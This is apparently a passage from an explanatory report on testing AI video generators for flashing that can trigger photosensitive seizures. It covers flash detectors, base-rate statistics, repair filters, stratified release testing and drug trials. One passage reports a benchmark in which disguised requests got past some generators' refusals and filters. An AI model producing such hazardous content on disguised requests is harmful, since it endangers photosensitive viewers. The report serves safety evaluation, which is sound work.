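Movement makes flashes harder to detect. When a camera pans across a fence, each point on the screen brightens and darkens although nothing in the scene is flashing. Running feet and passing trains have the same effect. Both the ITU's example detector and the main commercial tool estimate the motion and compensate for it before looking for flashes. But no standard specifies how fast something must move before viewers perceive it as flicker, so two programs that correctly follow the same standard could give different results for the same clip.

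### Four tools compared

The Harding Flash and Pattern Analyser (HardingFPA), from the British company Cambridge Research Systems, has been on sale since 2001. *Venera's Pulsar QC Solution First To Offer Photosensitive Epilepsy (PSE) Detection*, a trade report in The Broadcast Bridge that reads like a vendor's announcement, calls it the "de facto standard" for this kind of test. The report also describes an extension to high dynamic range video that uses the ITU's limits. Other companies license the analyser for their own quality-control software, and a clip that passes can receive a certificate.

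PEAT uses an earlier version of the same engine, adapted to the web guidelines WCAG 2.0. It detects luminance flashes and red flashes but not patterns, and it still uses the older WCAG formula for red flashes. It accepts only AVI files smaller than two gigabytes, at 1024 by 768 pixels and 25 or 30 frames per second. The Trace Center says it did not design PEAT for commercial video or games. The frame rate limit could cause PEAT to miss flashing. To test a video that runs at 50 frames per second, a developer might drop every second frame. If the video alternated between light and dark frames, the remaining frames would all be identical and the flashing would disappear. The tool is "breaking in slow motion", according to the Trace Center's *D2*, a page about its planned open-source replacement. On the same page, Jordan, who is building the replacement, describes "a real shortage of tools that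 do this accurately".

The game publisher Electronic Arts (2023) released a detector, IRIS, as open-source software. IRIS draws on WCAG and the ISO display standard, according to PyPI's *IRIS-Py*, the download page for a Python version. The detector checks for luminance and red flashes in a sliding one-second window, and can optionally check for patterns. A plugin described in Electronic Arts' *2024 accessibility patent pledge* runs the analysis inside a game while developers play it. The Python version's results can differ slightly from the original's when a value is very close to a threshold, because the two round numbers differently.

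Apple's *Video Flashing Reduction* (2023) instead describes an algorithm that calculates the average luminance of each whole frame and tracks how it changes. The algorithm then filters these changes to pick out the rates people are most sensitive to, and produces a risk score from 0 to 100. Apple based the filters on a model of how visible flicker is, after finding that the model roughly matched people's ratings of discomfort. The score is therefore an estimate of discomfort, and a low score doesn't mean that a clip meets any published limit.

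Averaging over the frame can also hide flashes. If the left half of the screen brightens whenever the right half darkens by the same amount, the average stays constant and the risk score is zero, even though the whole screen is flashing. Flashes that alternate between red and blue of equal luminance would also score zero, and Apple's description includes no separate check for red or for patterns. Real clips seldom cancel out exactly, but partial cancellation would still lower the score.

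| Tool | Limits applied | Patterns | High dynamic range | What it analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardingFPA | broadcasting limits, including ITU's and Japan's | yes | yes | recorded video |
| PEAT | WCAG 2.0 | no | not listed | recorded video, in one format |
| IRIS | based on WCAG and ISO | optional | not listed | recorded video, or a game as it runs |
| Video Flashing Reduction | none; produces a risk score | not described | takes the screen's peak brightness as an input | video as it plays, or a file |

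Jordan and Vanderheiden say that neither IRIS nor Apple's tool strictly follows any international standard. Their survey covers more than a dozen detectors and gives no error rate for any of them.

Some researchers have tested detectors they built themselves. In *Detecting and defending against seizure-inducing GIFs in social media*, South, Saffo and Borkin (2021) tested their browser extension on simulated animations and animations from social media. The extension uses most of WCAG's flash rules but replaces the strict area limit with a quarter of the screen, so it would pass some animations that WCAG fails.

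Kothari and Srivastava tested Flikcer on only four online videos. It found no triggers in a calm nature film and 145 in a ten-minute battle scene. It processed the battle scene at about 100 frames per second, several times faster than normal playback. They divided the number of triggers by the number of frames and concluded that 0.83% of the scene was harmful. In their published code, however, each trigger represents at least a second of video, so the triggers cover at least about a fifth of the scene.

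### What an error rate means when hazardous clips are rare

*FlashGuard* (Pendyala, 2025) reports error rates for a detector meant to run in real time on a viewer's own screen. No public collection of seizure-provoking videos was available, so Pendyala generated 1,000 ten-second clips in which the background, a shape in the foreground, or both could flash at various rates. Pendyala used PEAT to label each clip risky or safe, then trained a statistical model on 800 of them. The model's only input was the average change in colour from one frame to the next, and it learned the threshold above which PEAT was likely to label a clip risky.

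In a test on 200 clips, the model caught 86 of the 100 that PEAT rated risky and passed 74 of the 100 it rated safe. Its AUC was 0.90. That is a good result for a single number, but it probably depends a lot on the use of synthetic clips. If a clip flashes at a steady rate throughout, the average change rises with the flash rate. Real footage may flash for only one second in a minute, and the flashing would then have little effect on the average, a problem that can also affect VBench's flickering score.

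A second weakness is that the labels come from PEAT, so a score of 86 out of 100 measures agreement with PEAT. No photosensitive people took part. If PEAT misses a hazard, such as a striped pattern, a detector that copied PEAT perfectly would miss it too. Pendyala may be right that the WCAG limits are too narrow because they cover only luminance and red flashes, but a study that takes its labels from a WCAG tool can't show this.

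Half of the test clips were risky, which would be an extraordinary proportion for a video generator. Suppose instead that 1% of clips are hazardous and that the error rates stay the same. Among 10,000 clips, the detector would catch 86 of the 100 hazardous ones and raise false alarms on 26% of the 9,900 safe ones, or 2,574 clips. Of its 2,660 alarms, only 3.2% would be correct. In general, if p is the share of clips that are hazardous, s the share of hazardous clips that the detector catches, and f the share of safe clips that it flags by mistake, then

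share of alarms that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The table keeps s at 86% and varies the other two.

| Safe clips flagged by mistake | Correct alarms if 1 clip in 100 is hazardous | Correct alarms if 1 clip in 1,000 is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| 26%, as in Pendyala's test | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 46% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 46% |

Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing a detector when hazardous clips are rare. If 1% of clips were hazardous, Pendyala's model would classify 74% of clips correctly, while a program that passed every clip would classify 99% correctly and miss every hazardous one.

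A 3% success rate among alarms might be tolerable if each alarm only led to a second, more exact check, because the detector would still have reduced the number of clips to check from 10,000 to 2,660. But the 14 hazardous clips that the detector passed would never get the second check. These programs are also fast enough that a developer could run the exact check on every clip from the start.

The exact check is a program that applies the standard directly rather than learning a threshold from examples. It gives the same file the same result every time. Because it measures rate, brightness and area separately, it would distinguish the two clips from the previous section that each had ten changes and the same flickering score. Relative to the standard, its only errors come from how the programmer handled details such as colour conversion, movement and rounding. Developers can look for those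 errors without involving patients by making clips just above and just below each limit and checking that the program classifies them correctly.

Even a perfect match to the standard would not rule out seizures, since the limits leave some photosensitive people at risk.

Applying the standard directly is slower, but sampling can speed it up. Pendyala's system samples a grid of 50 by 50 points, 99.7% fewer than the 786,432 pixels on a 1024 by 768 screen. Even the smallest flashing area that can fail WCAG, if it were in one piece, would cover about 70 of those points. A program could use the same grid to count flashes.

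### What the file leaves out

*A case study of a strobe GIF and photosensitive epilepsy* (Trace Center, 2022) examines a looping animation of a red beacon light, 128 pixels square. The brightness change is clearly large enough to count as a flash. The loop lasts 340 milliseconds, so it repeats 2.9 times a second, just within the limit of three, but reflections inside the beacon may flash faster than that. At its original size the animation passes anyway, because its 16,384 pixels are fewer than the 21,824 required to fail WCAG.

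The researchers then enlarged the animation to three times its width and height and ran it through PEAT, where it failed for both luminance and red flashes. Only its size on the page had changed, which depends on the page's author and on whether the viewer zooms in. If every pixel flashed, enlarging it by only 16% would put it over the area limit.

The Trace Center says that several copies close together might also be hazardous. Two copies side by side have 32,768 pixels, so they could exceed the limit if about two-thirds of them flashed at the same time. A detector that checked each file separately would pass both. The same could happen on any page that plays several clips at once, such as a gallery of generated videos.

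A detector that checks a file also has to assume a screen and a viewing distance, because the file contains neither. Apple's algorithm runs on the viewer's device and can take the picture size and the screen's peak brightness as inputs. Other detectors have to assume typical viewing conditions. The usual assumption of 200 cd/m2 for white doesn't suit cinemas, where white is only 48 cd/m2 and the audience's eyes have adapted to the dark. Viewers there may respond to changes too small to count under the standards. Jordan and Vanderheiden say nobody knows how much protection simply scaling down the limits would give, and some recent feature films have caused seizures.

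When viewers control what happens on the screen, results may differ from one test to the next. *Photosensitive accessibility for interactive data visualizations* reports tests of 1,132 interactive and animated charts and maps, in which the same chart's risk score varied significantly depending on who used it. The researchers propose testing mainly the features that the designer controls most. This is reasonable for a chart with a fixed set of colours, but harder to apply to a world model, where no scene is fixed in advance.

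The standards also set no threshold for flashing that stays just within the limits for more than five seconds, so each developer has picked its own rule. PEAT gives a warning when at least 80% of the images in a five-second sequence contain flashing at a third or more of the level that would fail the British broadcasting rules. HardingFPA also uses 80% of five seconds, but its makers have not published what counts as close to the limit. IRIS checks for extended flashing of four seconds or more. The same clip could therefore get a warning from one tool and none from another.

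Software also applies the same limits for every viewer, although some people react to flashing within those limits. Jordan and Vanderheiden mention a case report of someone who could respond to merely imagining flashes, and no image check could protect that person. For less extreme cases, software could report the measured rate, brightness and area along with the pass or fail, which would allow a stricter threshold for a particular person.

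### Repairing a clip automatically

Once a detector has found hazardous flashing, software can often reduce it. Microsoft's *Xbox Accessibility Guideline 118* lists the basic remedies for developers: lower the contrast, slow the flashing, shrink the flashing area, or make a saturated red less saturated.

Dimming is the simplest correction. A filter that darkened the failing clip from the earlier example by a third would reduce its luminance changes from 28.9 to 19.3 cd/m2, just under the threshold. But dimming does not help with red flashes under the current WCAG rule, which depends on the proportions of red, green and blue. Darkening all three equally leaves those proportions unchanged.

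Temporal smoothing blends each frame with earlier ones, so sudden changes become gradual. The best evidence for any repair comes from a filter of this kind, which Japanese researchers built to reduce flicker faster than ten cycles a second. Jordan and Vanderheiden report that it eliminated the photoparoxysmal response in all 11 photosensitive patients tested. With so few patients, the filter could still fail for up to 24% of photosensitive people, at 95% confidence. But the test measured a response in people at risk, which most other tests of repair have not done.

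Pendyala's FlashGuard combines both methods by darkening the flashing area and overlaying the average colour of the previous 15 frames. On 200 clips that PEAT had marked as high-risk, this cut the number of frames in which PEAT detected flashing by 92%. That figure is another average over frames, and Pendyala doesn't report how many of the 200 clips passed afterwards. If each clip kept 8% of its flashing frames, all 200 could still fail. Pendyala also found that white flashes needed more darkening over dark colours than over light ones, presumably because they stand out more. In live use, FlashGuard can't measure how strong a flash is, so it assumes a fixed strength.

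Apple's method reduces contrast and brightness together, in proportion to the logarithm of the risk score. With the default settings, a score of 10 shrinks differences in brightness to about 37.5% of the original, and a score of 100 removes all contrast, leaving a plain grey picture. In Apple's example, a screen alternates between 100 and 500 cd/m2 twelve times a second for three seconds, and the filter greatly reduces the contrast after the first few flashes. FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video program, includes a filter whose effect resembles a cross-fade. According to Jordan and Vanderheiden, neither filter has been formally tested with photosensitive people.

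Cutting out the flashing frames is less reliable. Flikcer does this, but each cut joins two frames that weren't next to each other, which can create a new jump in brightness. Kothari and Srivastava therefore let users repeat the process up to five times, but they don't report whether the resulting videos met the limits.

Filters that work on live video also can't react to flashing until some of it has appeared. Apple acknowledges that the first few flashes may get through. W3C's *Understanding Success Criterion 2.3.1* suggests freezing the image or lowering the contrast once software detects three flashes within a second. This keeps the video within the limit but still exposes the viewer to three flashes. A generated clip is usually a complete file before anyone watches it, so a developer can repair the first flash along with the rest, then run the detector again.

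## How could subgroup testing find the harm before release?

Even with a reliable flash detector, a developer has to decide which clips to test and how to summarise the results. Testing a random sample and reporting one overall pass rate would hide the hazard again. Stratified evaluation avoids this by sampling each group or type of output separately and reporting a result for each. There seems to be no complete public test of this kind for flashing in generated video, but statisticians and drug researchers have long used most of its parts.

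### Alternatives to the mean

Suppose a developer sorts the requests users send to a video generator into four groups, or strata, and measures how often the requests in each group lead to a hazardous clip. These figures are invented.

| Type of request | Share of use | Hazardous clips |
|---|---|---|
| People talking and other still scenes | 60% | 0% |
| Landscapes and travel | 30% | 0.01% |
| Sport, action and fast cuts | 9% | 0.2% |
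| Concerts, storms and other changing light | 1% | 8% |

The mean, weighted by share of use, is 0.101%, or about one clip in 1,000. The simplest alternative to publishing only this mean is to publish the table's last column, which lets a reader work out that nearly 80% of the hazardous clips come from 1% of the requests.

A developer who needs a single number can use the worst-group score, which is the highest rate in any group:

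worst-group score = max(r₁, r₂, …)

The score here is 8%, and it can rise while the mean falls. If a new version of the model cut the rate for sport and action to 0.05% but raised the rate for concerts and storms to 9%, the mean would fall slightly, to 0.098%.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that banks use for large losses, is the mean over the worst-affected fraction. If α is that fraction and u is the share of all requests that each group contributes to it, then

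CVaR = (u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + …) / α

The worst 5% of requests in the table are all the concerts and storms (1%) and some of the sport and action (4%). The CVaR is therefore (0.01 × 8% + 0.04 × 0.2%) / 0.05, or about 1.8%. For the worst 1% of requests, the CVaR is 8%, the same as the worst-group score, and for all requests it is the mean.

When the susceptible group is tiny, CVaR depends heavily on the chosen fraction. In the earlier example, one viewer in 4,000 had a 10% risk of a seizure. The CVaR for the worst-affected 5% of that audience is 0.05%, and it reaches 10% only when the fraction is 1/4,000 or smaller.

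For a release test, grouping requests is more useful than grouping viewers. The published image limits already serve as a proxy for susceptible viewers, so the developer mainly needs to know which requests produce clips that exceed those limits.

### Small samples, many groups and missing groups

Results for small groups are noisy. A random sample of 3,000 requests would include only about 30 for concerts and storms, and there is an 8% chance that none of the resulting clips would be hazardous. If the developer instead generated 750 clips for each of the four groups, the same total would include about 60 hazardous clips of concerts and storms, and the 95% margin of error on that group's rate would be about two percentage points. This method, called enriched sampling, deliberately over-represents the cases in which harm is most likely. The developer can still estimate the mean for ordinary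 use by weighting each group's rate by its share of use.

When a developer tests many groups, the worst group's score is partly due to chance. With 20 groups, 100 clips each, and a true rate of 1% in every group, there is an 81% chance that at least one group will have a measured rate of 3% or more. Testing new clips from that group would show whether it is really worse than the others. Each hazardous clip that an accurate detector finds is still worth investigating, however many groups there are, because sampling doesn't change whether a clip exceeds the limits. To show with 95% confidence that all 20 groups are below a given rate, a developer needs only about twice as many clean clips per group as for a single group.

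Groups that nobody thought to list are harder to catch, because a worst-group score covers only the groups in the table. Developers can partly address this by including a random sample of real requests on any subject, and by sorting all the clips by the number of flashes in their worst second and checking the top of the list. CVaR needs no group labels when applied to these flash counts. If ten clips out of 10,000 have eight flashes in their worst second and the rest have none, the mean is 0.008 flashes, but the mean over the worst 0.1% is eight. Those ten clips might share a subject that belongs in the next version of the table. These methods will still miss any subject that has no clips in the test.

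### Why not ask photosensitive people to rate the clips?

The panel of 29 photosensitive people described earlier could expose a hazardous clip only by having seizures, about three per clip on average at the assumed 10% risk. In the example with 750 clips of concerts and storms, showing the panel the 60 hazardous clips would cause about 174 seizures. Such a test is indefensible when software can measure the same clips without hurting anyone. For psychological harms, that alternative may not exist.

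The panel would also be hard to recruit and would not represent the audience. Jordan and Vanderheiden note that regular screening for photosensitivity is uncommon, so most recruits would already have a diagnosis. Many would be taking medication that weakens their response, as 11 of the 13 photosensitive patients in one drug trial were. A medicated adult might safely watch a clip that would give an undiagnosed twelve-year-old a first seizure.

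The developer also could not rely on what the panel reported. *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials* describes a study of 36 patients in which only about half noticed the muscle jerks that the flashing evoked.

### How drug trials work with photosensitive volunteers

Medical researchers expose photosensitive people to flashing light in small trials of new antiseizure drugs. They use the photoparoxysmal response as a surrogate for a seizure and stop the light as soon as the response spreads across the brain. According to the same two-part review from 2025, researchers have tested 35 drugs this way over about 50 years.

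A typical trial lasts three days. Patients take a placebo on the first day and a single dose of the drug on the second, and on the third the researchers check how long the effect lasts. About once an hour, a technician flashes a lamp at up to 15 rates, from 2 to 60 flashes a second. Each burst lasts no more than five seconds, followed by at least five seconds of rest. The technician starts at the lowest rate and moves up until the EEG shows a generalised response, then jumps to the highest rate and moves down until it shows another. This finds both ends of the patient's sensitive range without testing the rates in between.

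The patient's score is the number of test rates within that range. Someone who responds from 13 to 30 flashes a second scores 7, because seven of the test rates fall in that range. A drop of at least three steps counts as an effect. Researchers compare each patient only with their own results on placebo, and the specialist who reads the EEGs does not know which treatment the patient had.

Most trials need only four to six patients per dose. About three-quarters of photosensitive patients respond to an effective drug, so the chance that none of four would respond is 0.4%. For the drug darigabat, researchers calculated that eight patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 2.7 steps. Seven took part, and the drug abolished the response in six, according to *Established and emerging GABAA receptor pharmacotherapy for epilepsy*.

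The trial in which 11 of 13 patients took medication shows how the safeguards work. In *Kv7 potassium channel activation with ICA-105665 reduces photoparoxysmal EEG responses*, Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité, Biton and colleagues (2013) gave single doses of an experimental drug to groups of four or six adults. Ethics boards had approved the protocol, every patient had given written consent, and a committee reviewed safety after each group before anyone could receive a higher dose. The drug narrowed the sensitive range in one of four patients at 100 mg, none of four at 200 mg, two of four at 400 mg and four of six at 500 mg.

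The first patient to take 600 mg had a brief generalised seizure within an hour, before the technician restarted the flashing. Her last tonic-clonic seizure had been eight years earlier. The blood level of her usual medication had fallen by almost half since screening, which may have contributed. Under the trial's rule for this situation, no one else received that dose. Even with careful supervision, these studies carry some risk.

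*Methodology of photic stimulation revisited* (Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité, Rubboli and colleagues, 2012) sets out similar precautions for routine EEG tests in Europe. Staff should have rescue medication at hand and should not ask patients to stop their usual drugs beforehand, because withdrawal raises the risk of a seizure. Relatives in the room should also give consent, since they will see the flashes too.

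These trials can reveal harms that tests on healthy people miss. Healthy volunteers tolerated single doses of up to 300 mg of the drug Org 6370, and only nausea limited the dose. *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials* describes four photosensitive patients who took it. The first three, who took 500, 500 and 100 mg, had more frequent and more severe muscle jerks, and one of them then had a tonic-clonic seizure. Even 50 mg widened the patients' sensitive range, and the drug's development ended there. Another drug, taltrimide, increased the photosensitive response by more than half in four of eight patients, and it also made seizures more frequent in a separate trial of 27 people with drug-resistant epilepsy.

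Small trials are good at detecting large effects but often miss uncommon ones. If a side effect occurs in 10% of patients, a trial of four would miss it about two-thirds of the time. Results can also depend on details of the method. The antiseizure drug carbamazepine reduced the response in all four patients who drank it as a liquid, but in only one of six who took tablets. The reviewers, who report consultancy fees from several drug companies, attribute the difference to the tablets' slow absorption and to testing that stopped after six hours.

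Researchers have used the same approach with screens. For people with known photosensitivity, the European protocol includes a second level of testing that can cover television, video games and striped patterns. *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures*, a review of such studies, lists a 1979 experiment with 21 patients aged 6 to 31, of whom 16 were sensitive to a black-and-white television and 13 to a colour one. In a second experiment with eight patients, a small screen was less provocative than a large one at the same distance.

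A laboratory could check the detector by testing a few generated clips in this way. It could begin with clips far inside the limits and stop at the first generalised response. If 20 patients watched clips that the detector had passed and none responded, the true response rate among such patients could still be as high as 14%. Such a result would be useful evidence about the detector, but the method is far too slow and risky for screening thousands of clips.

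### A test programme for a video generator

A developer could combine these methods into a programme that exposes no susceptible person to an unscreened clip. Most parts of the programme have precedents, but the combination is a proposal.

| Part of the programme | Status |
|---|---|
| Separate results for each type of request | tried in several video safety benchmarks |
| Direct and disguised requests for flashing | tried by Potter and colleagues, with a judge that received ten still frames |
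| Ordinary requests that may flash by accident | proposal |
| Several clips from each request | tried with image models; a proposal for flashing |
| Flash detector on every clip | routine in broadcasting and at some game companies; a proposal for generated video |
| Expert review of borderline clips | proposal |
| Advice from affected people | tried by CD Projekt Red, after it had released its game |
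| Release rule for the worst stratum | proposal |
| Importance sampling | tried with language models; a proposal for video |

The developer first chooses the strata. Ordinary requests could be divided into five: a random sample of real use, scenes with changing light, scenes with action and fast cuts, scenes with bold regular patterns, and children's animation. Children's animation should be its own stratum because so many of its viewers are at the age when photosensitive epilepsy usually begins. If the product lets users edit finished clips, each stratum should include some edits.

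Adversarial requests need separate strata, one for open requests for a hazardous effect and one for disguised requests. Results from these strata shouldn't count towards an estimate for ordinary use, since the failure rate depends on the testers' skill. The developer can publish the rates and withhold the prompts.

Disguising harmful requests had mixed effects in the benchmark by Potter and colleagues, across all the types of harm it tested. With Amazon's Nova Reel, 19% of direct requests got past the refusals and filters, compared with 54% of disguised ones. But six of the seven generators made fewer harmful videos from disguised requests. The researchers think the models had trouble following the more complicated wording. If so, disguised requests will become more dangerous as models get better at following instructions.

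If the benchmark's 780 prompts were evenly divided among its categories, the category that includes photosensitive epilepsy had 60 prompts. Even if a perfect flash detector found no hazardous clips in 60 results, the true rate of hazardous clips could still be nearly 5%.

The developer then generates clips, repeating at least some of the requests. A generator can produce a different clip each time it receives the same request, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticises current safety evaluations for ignoring this variation. If a request leads to a hazardous clip one time in 20, a single attempt will miss the problem 95% of the time, while 30 attempts will miss it 21% of the time. However, repetition cannot replace a wide range of requests. If 1% of the requests in a stratum always produce hazardous flashing, a test with 100 requests has a 37% chance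 of including none of them, however often the developer repeats each one. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to write more requests and repeat only those whose clips come close to a limit.

Software then checks every frame of every clip at the largest size the product will show. If a clip loops, the software also checks the transition from the last frame to the first. It should record the flash rate, brightness change and flashing area as well as whether the clip passed, so the developer can see how close each clip came to failing. A flicker score from a quality benchmark can't replace this check. *WBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for interactive world models, still calculates flicker the same way as VBench.

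A person will need to judge some clips, including those just inside a limit, long sequences of permitted flashing, and camera movements that two detectors classify differently. A specialist in broadcast compliance or photosensitive epilepsy could review these from graphs and individual frames, without playing them at full speed. The developer should decide in advance what counts as borderline and treat a clip as hazardous if the reviewers disagree. Otherwise, a team under pressure to release could explain away failures one at a time.

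People with photosensitive epilepsy can contribute without watching any test clips. They know which kinds of scene have caused them trouble, whether they would notice a warning, and what they do when a video starts to flash. Their accounts might reveal a missing stratum. The developer should describe the clips to them in writing, because even a still frame with bold stripes can trigger a seizure. The developer should also consult them before release and pay them. Neither happened with Liana Ruppert and *Cyberpunk 2077*.

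### A release rule for the worst stratum

The rule of three also applies to clips. If none of n tested clips fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Clips with no failure | Upper bound on the rate | Possible hazardous clips per million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

So 3,000 clean clips are consistent with up to 1,000 hazardous clips per million. This bound holds only for the model version the developer tested, and only if the test requests are a random sample of requests in that stratum.

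A simple release rule would require 3,000 clips without a failure in each ordinary stratum. Good results in one stratum then couldn't make up for failures in another. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% in one stratum would have only a 5% chance of passing there. But this rule would also reject many good models. If the true rate were 0.01% in all five strata, a model would have a 74% chance of passing in any one of them but only a 22% chance of passing in all five.

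The test works better with a larger sample and a few allowed failures. Suppose each stratum passes if at most four of its 10,000 clips are hazardous. A stratum with a true rate of 0.1% would have about a 3% chance of passing, while the model with a rate of 0.01% throughout would have a 98% chance of passing all five. The test would require 50,000 clips, or 139 hours of video at ten seconds each. A real-time detector on one computer could check them in under six days. Generating the clips would probably cost much more than checking them.

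The developer has to set the sample size and the number of permitted failures before the test begins, because someone who keeps generating clips until the results look good enough will eventually pass a bad model by luck. After a failure, the developer should change the model and repeat the test with new requests, since the change might work only on the old ones.

The 0.1% threshold is a choice, and statistics can't show that it is acceptable. A service that produces millions of clips might want a limit of one in a million, and showing that it meets that limit would take three million clean clips per stratum.

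### Estimating rarer failures

Importance sampling can estimate a very low failure rate from far fewer outputs. The developer alters a copy of the model so that it fails more often, generates clips from the copy, and then corrects for the alteration. Each clip gets a weight w, which is the probability that the original model would produce it divided by the probability that the altered copy would. If h is 1 for a hazardous clip and 0 for any other, the estimated failure rate of the original is

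p = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ) / n

For example, suppose the original makes a hazardous clip once in 10,000 attempts and the copy does so once in ten. If the alteration makes every hazardous clip 1,000 times as likely, each hazardous clip from the copy gets a weight of 0.001. A sample of 500 clips from the copy would contain about 50 hazardous ones, so the estimated rate for the original would be 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The 95% margin of error would be about a quarter of the estimate. Sampling directly from the original would take about 550,000 clips to reach the same precision, and a sample of only 500 would have a 95% chance of containing no hazardous clips.

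These numbers are close to what researchers have achieved with text. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates harmful-output rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The researchers got these estimates by making deliberately unsafe versions of language models.

The method can fail badly if the altered copy rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose the original also produces hazardous flicker during camera movements, again once in 10,000 clips, but the alteration makes this a hundred times rarer. A sample of 500 clips would almost certainly contain none of it, so the estimate would look precise but be half the true rate. If one such clip did appear, its weight would be 100, and the estimate would jump to 20%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), another study of language models, calls this problem "under-coverage" and looks for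 altered models that make every kind of failure more likely by a similar factor.

The weights are easy to compute for a language model because it calculates a probability for each word it writes. Many video generators don't directly provide the probability of a finished clip, so researchers would have to adapt the method. In the meantime, a developer can apply the same idea to requests: test more of the risky ones, then weight the results by their share of real use, as in the stratified example. This reduces the number of clips needed to find the hazard, but it can't make failures more frequent within a stratum.

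### Why a filter may still be needed

A model that just meets the 0.1% limit could still produce 1,000 hazardous clips per million, and users will send requests that no tester thought of. A developer can reduce this risk by running the detector on every clip before the user sees it, then repairing or withholding those that exceed a limit. If the detector missed 1% of hazardous clips, ten of the 1,000 would still reach users. The developer could test that assumption on 300 clips known to exceed the limits, because detecting all 300 would put the upper bound on the miss rate at 1%. The clips should cover every kind of hazard and include many that are only slightly over a limit, where a detector is most likely to make mistakes.

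Video platforms do not seem to offer this protection. *Toward Accessible and Safe Live Streaming Using Distributed Content Filtering with MoQ* (2025) reports that its authors knew of no social media platform that converts videos to a seizure-safe version. It also notes that analysing many live streams in real time takes a great deal of computing power. For a company that generates video, checking each clip should add relatively little computation, because generating the clip almost certainly takes far more.

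The model would still need testing even if the filter worked perfectly, because a high failure rate would force the filter to alter or block many clips that users had legitimately requested. The case for testing is stronger for models that anyone can download, because users can run them without the developer's filter. The four open-source generators that Potter and colleagues tested had no filter to begin with. For downloadable models, the test before release may be the developer's only chance to find the hazard.

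## Does the same approach work for other rare harms?

Photosensitive seizures are unusually easy to test for because they meet five conditions. Researchers know what kind of person is susceptible, even if they can't identify the individuals. The trigger is physical. Standards bodies publish a limit for it, and software can check an image against that limit without exposing anyone to it. Finally, slowing or dimming a flash makes very little difference to other viewers.

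We can judge other rare harms by the same conditions. Two severe drug reactions meet most of them, although doctors prevent these reactions by screening patients rather than changing the drug. Chatbot conversations with people at risk of psychosis, mania or suicide are a much harder case.

### Screening the patient instead of the product

The HIV drug abacavir causes a dangerous immune reaction in some patients, usually within the first six weeks of treatment. Symptoms include fever, rash, nausea and headache, and a patient who restarts the drug after a reaction can die, according to *Human leukocyte antigen pharmacogenetics in infectious diseases*. The reaction is closely tied to a gene variant called HLA-B\*57:01. Abacavir binds to the protein that the variant produces, which causes the patient's immune cells to attack.

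The double-blind PREDICT-1 trial randomly assigned 1,956 patients to two groups. Doctors screened one group for the variant before treatment and withheld abacavir from carriers. The control group received the drug without screening. *Pharmacogenomics of antibacterial and antiviral therapies* reports that doctors diagnosed a reaction from symptoms in 7.8% of the control group and 3.4% of the screened group. A skin patch test, which checks for an immune response to the drug, confirmed reactions in 2.7% of the control group and none of the screened group.

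Screening prevented a little over half of the reactions as judged by symptoms alone, and all of them as judged by the patch test. Fever, rash and nausea have many causes, so doctors probably diagnosed some reactions that abacavir hadn't caused. The patch test probably missed some real ones too, since screening lowered the diagnosed rate by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.7% confirmed by the test.

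The risk varied widely between patients, which the overall rate did not show. According to *Parsing interindividual drug variability*, about 6% of patients carry the variant, and 47.9% of carriers who take abacavir have a confirmed reaction. That gives a mean risk of 0.06 × 47.9%, or 2.9%, close to the rate in the control group. Carriers are common enough to be much easier to study than photosensitive viewers. The trial would have included about 117 carriers, whereas 1,956 random viewers would have a 61% chance of including nobody with photosensitive epilepsy.

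The trial's participants were 84% white, which left some doubt about whether the results applied to other patients. A later study, SHAPE, found the variant in every confirmed case among both Black and white Americans. US and European regulators now require the test before treatment, according to *The Importance of Patient-Specific Factors for Hepatic Drug Response and Toxicity*.

Carbamazepine, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, can cause rarer reactions in which the skin blisters and peels. The milder form, Stevens-Johnson syndrome, kills up to 5% of patients, and toxic epidermal necrolysis kills up to 30%, according to *Real-World Efficiency of Pharmacogenetic Screening for Carbamazepine-Induced Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions*. The risk is strongly linked to another variant, HLA-B\*15:02, which up to 15% of Han Chinese and South East Asian people carry. Public hospitals and clinics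 in Hong Kong have routinely screened for the variant since 2008.

*HLA Association with Drug-Induced Adverse Reactions* describes a study in which 23 hospitals in Taiwan tested almost 5,000 people before treatment. The 7.7% who carried the variant were advised to take other drugs, and nobody in the study developed either skin reaction. *HLA Associations and Clinical Implications in T-Cell Mediated Drug Hypersensitivity Reactions* puts the historical rate in Taiwan at 0.23%, which would predict around ten cases. A comparison with past patients is weaker evidence than a randomised control group, but luck is very unlikely to explain the absence of cases.

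Screening for carbamazepine is much less precise than for abacavir. Even if every past case had been in a carrier, a rate of 0.23% in the population would mean that only about 3% of carriers react. Roughly 32 of every 33 carriers who avoid the drug would have taken it safely, compared with about half for abacavir. The carbamazepine test also misses a few people. The British guideline *HLA genotype testing for carbamazepine, oxcarbazepine and eslicarbazepine* describes a Thai study in which 32 of 34 patients with the skin reactions carried the variant. *HLA-B\*15:21 and carbamazepine-induced Stevens-Johnson syndrome* (Jaruthamsophon, Tipmanee and colleagues, 2017) reports on a patient who tested negative, took the drug and developed the syndrome anyway.

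Both programmes rely on a doctor who can order a test before the first dose and prescribe a different drug if the result shows a risk. Nobody orders a test before a person watches a video or opens a chatbot, and no genetic test shows who will develop a delusion while using a chatbot.

### How many chatbot users show signs of a crisis?

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite evidence against them. Mania is a state of extreme energy and confidence with little need for sleep. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of these conditions, and of two others, in a given week. The last column below assumes 800 million weekly users, a figure that Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* attributes to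 OpenAI's chief executive.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
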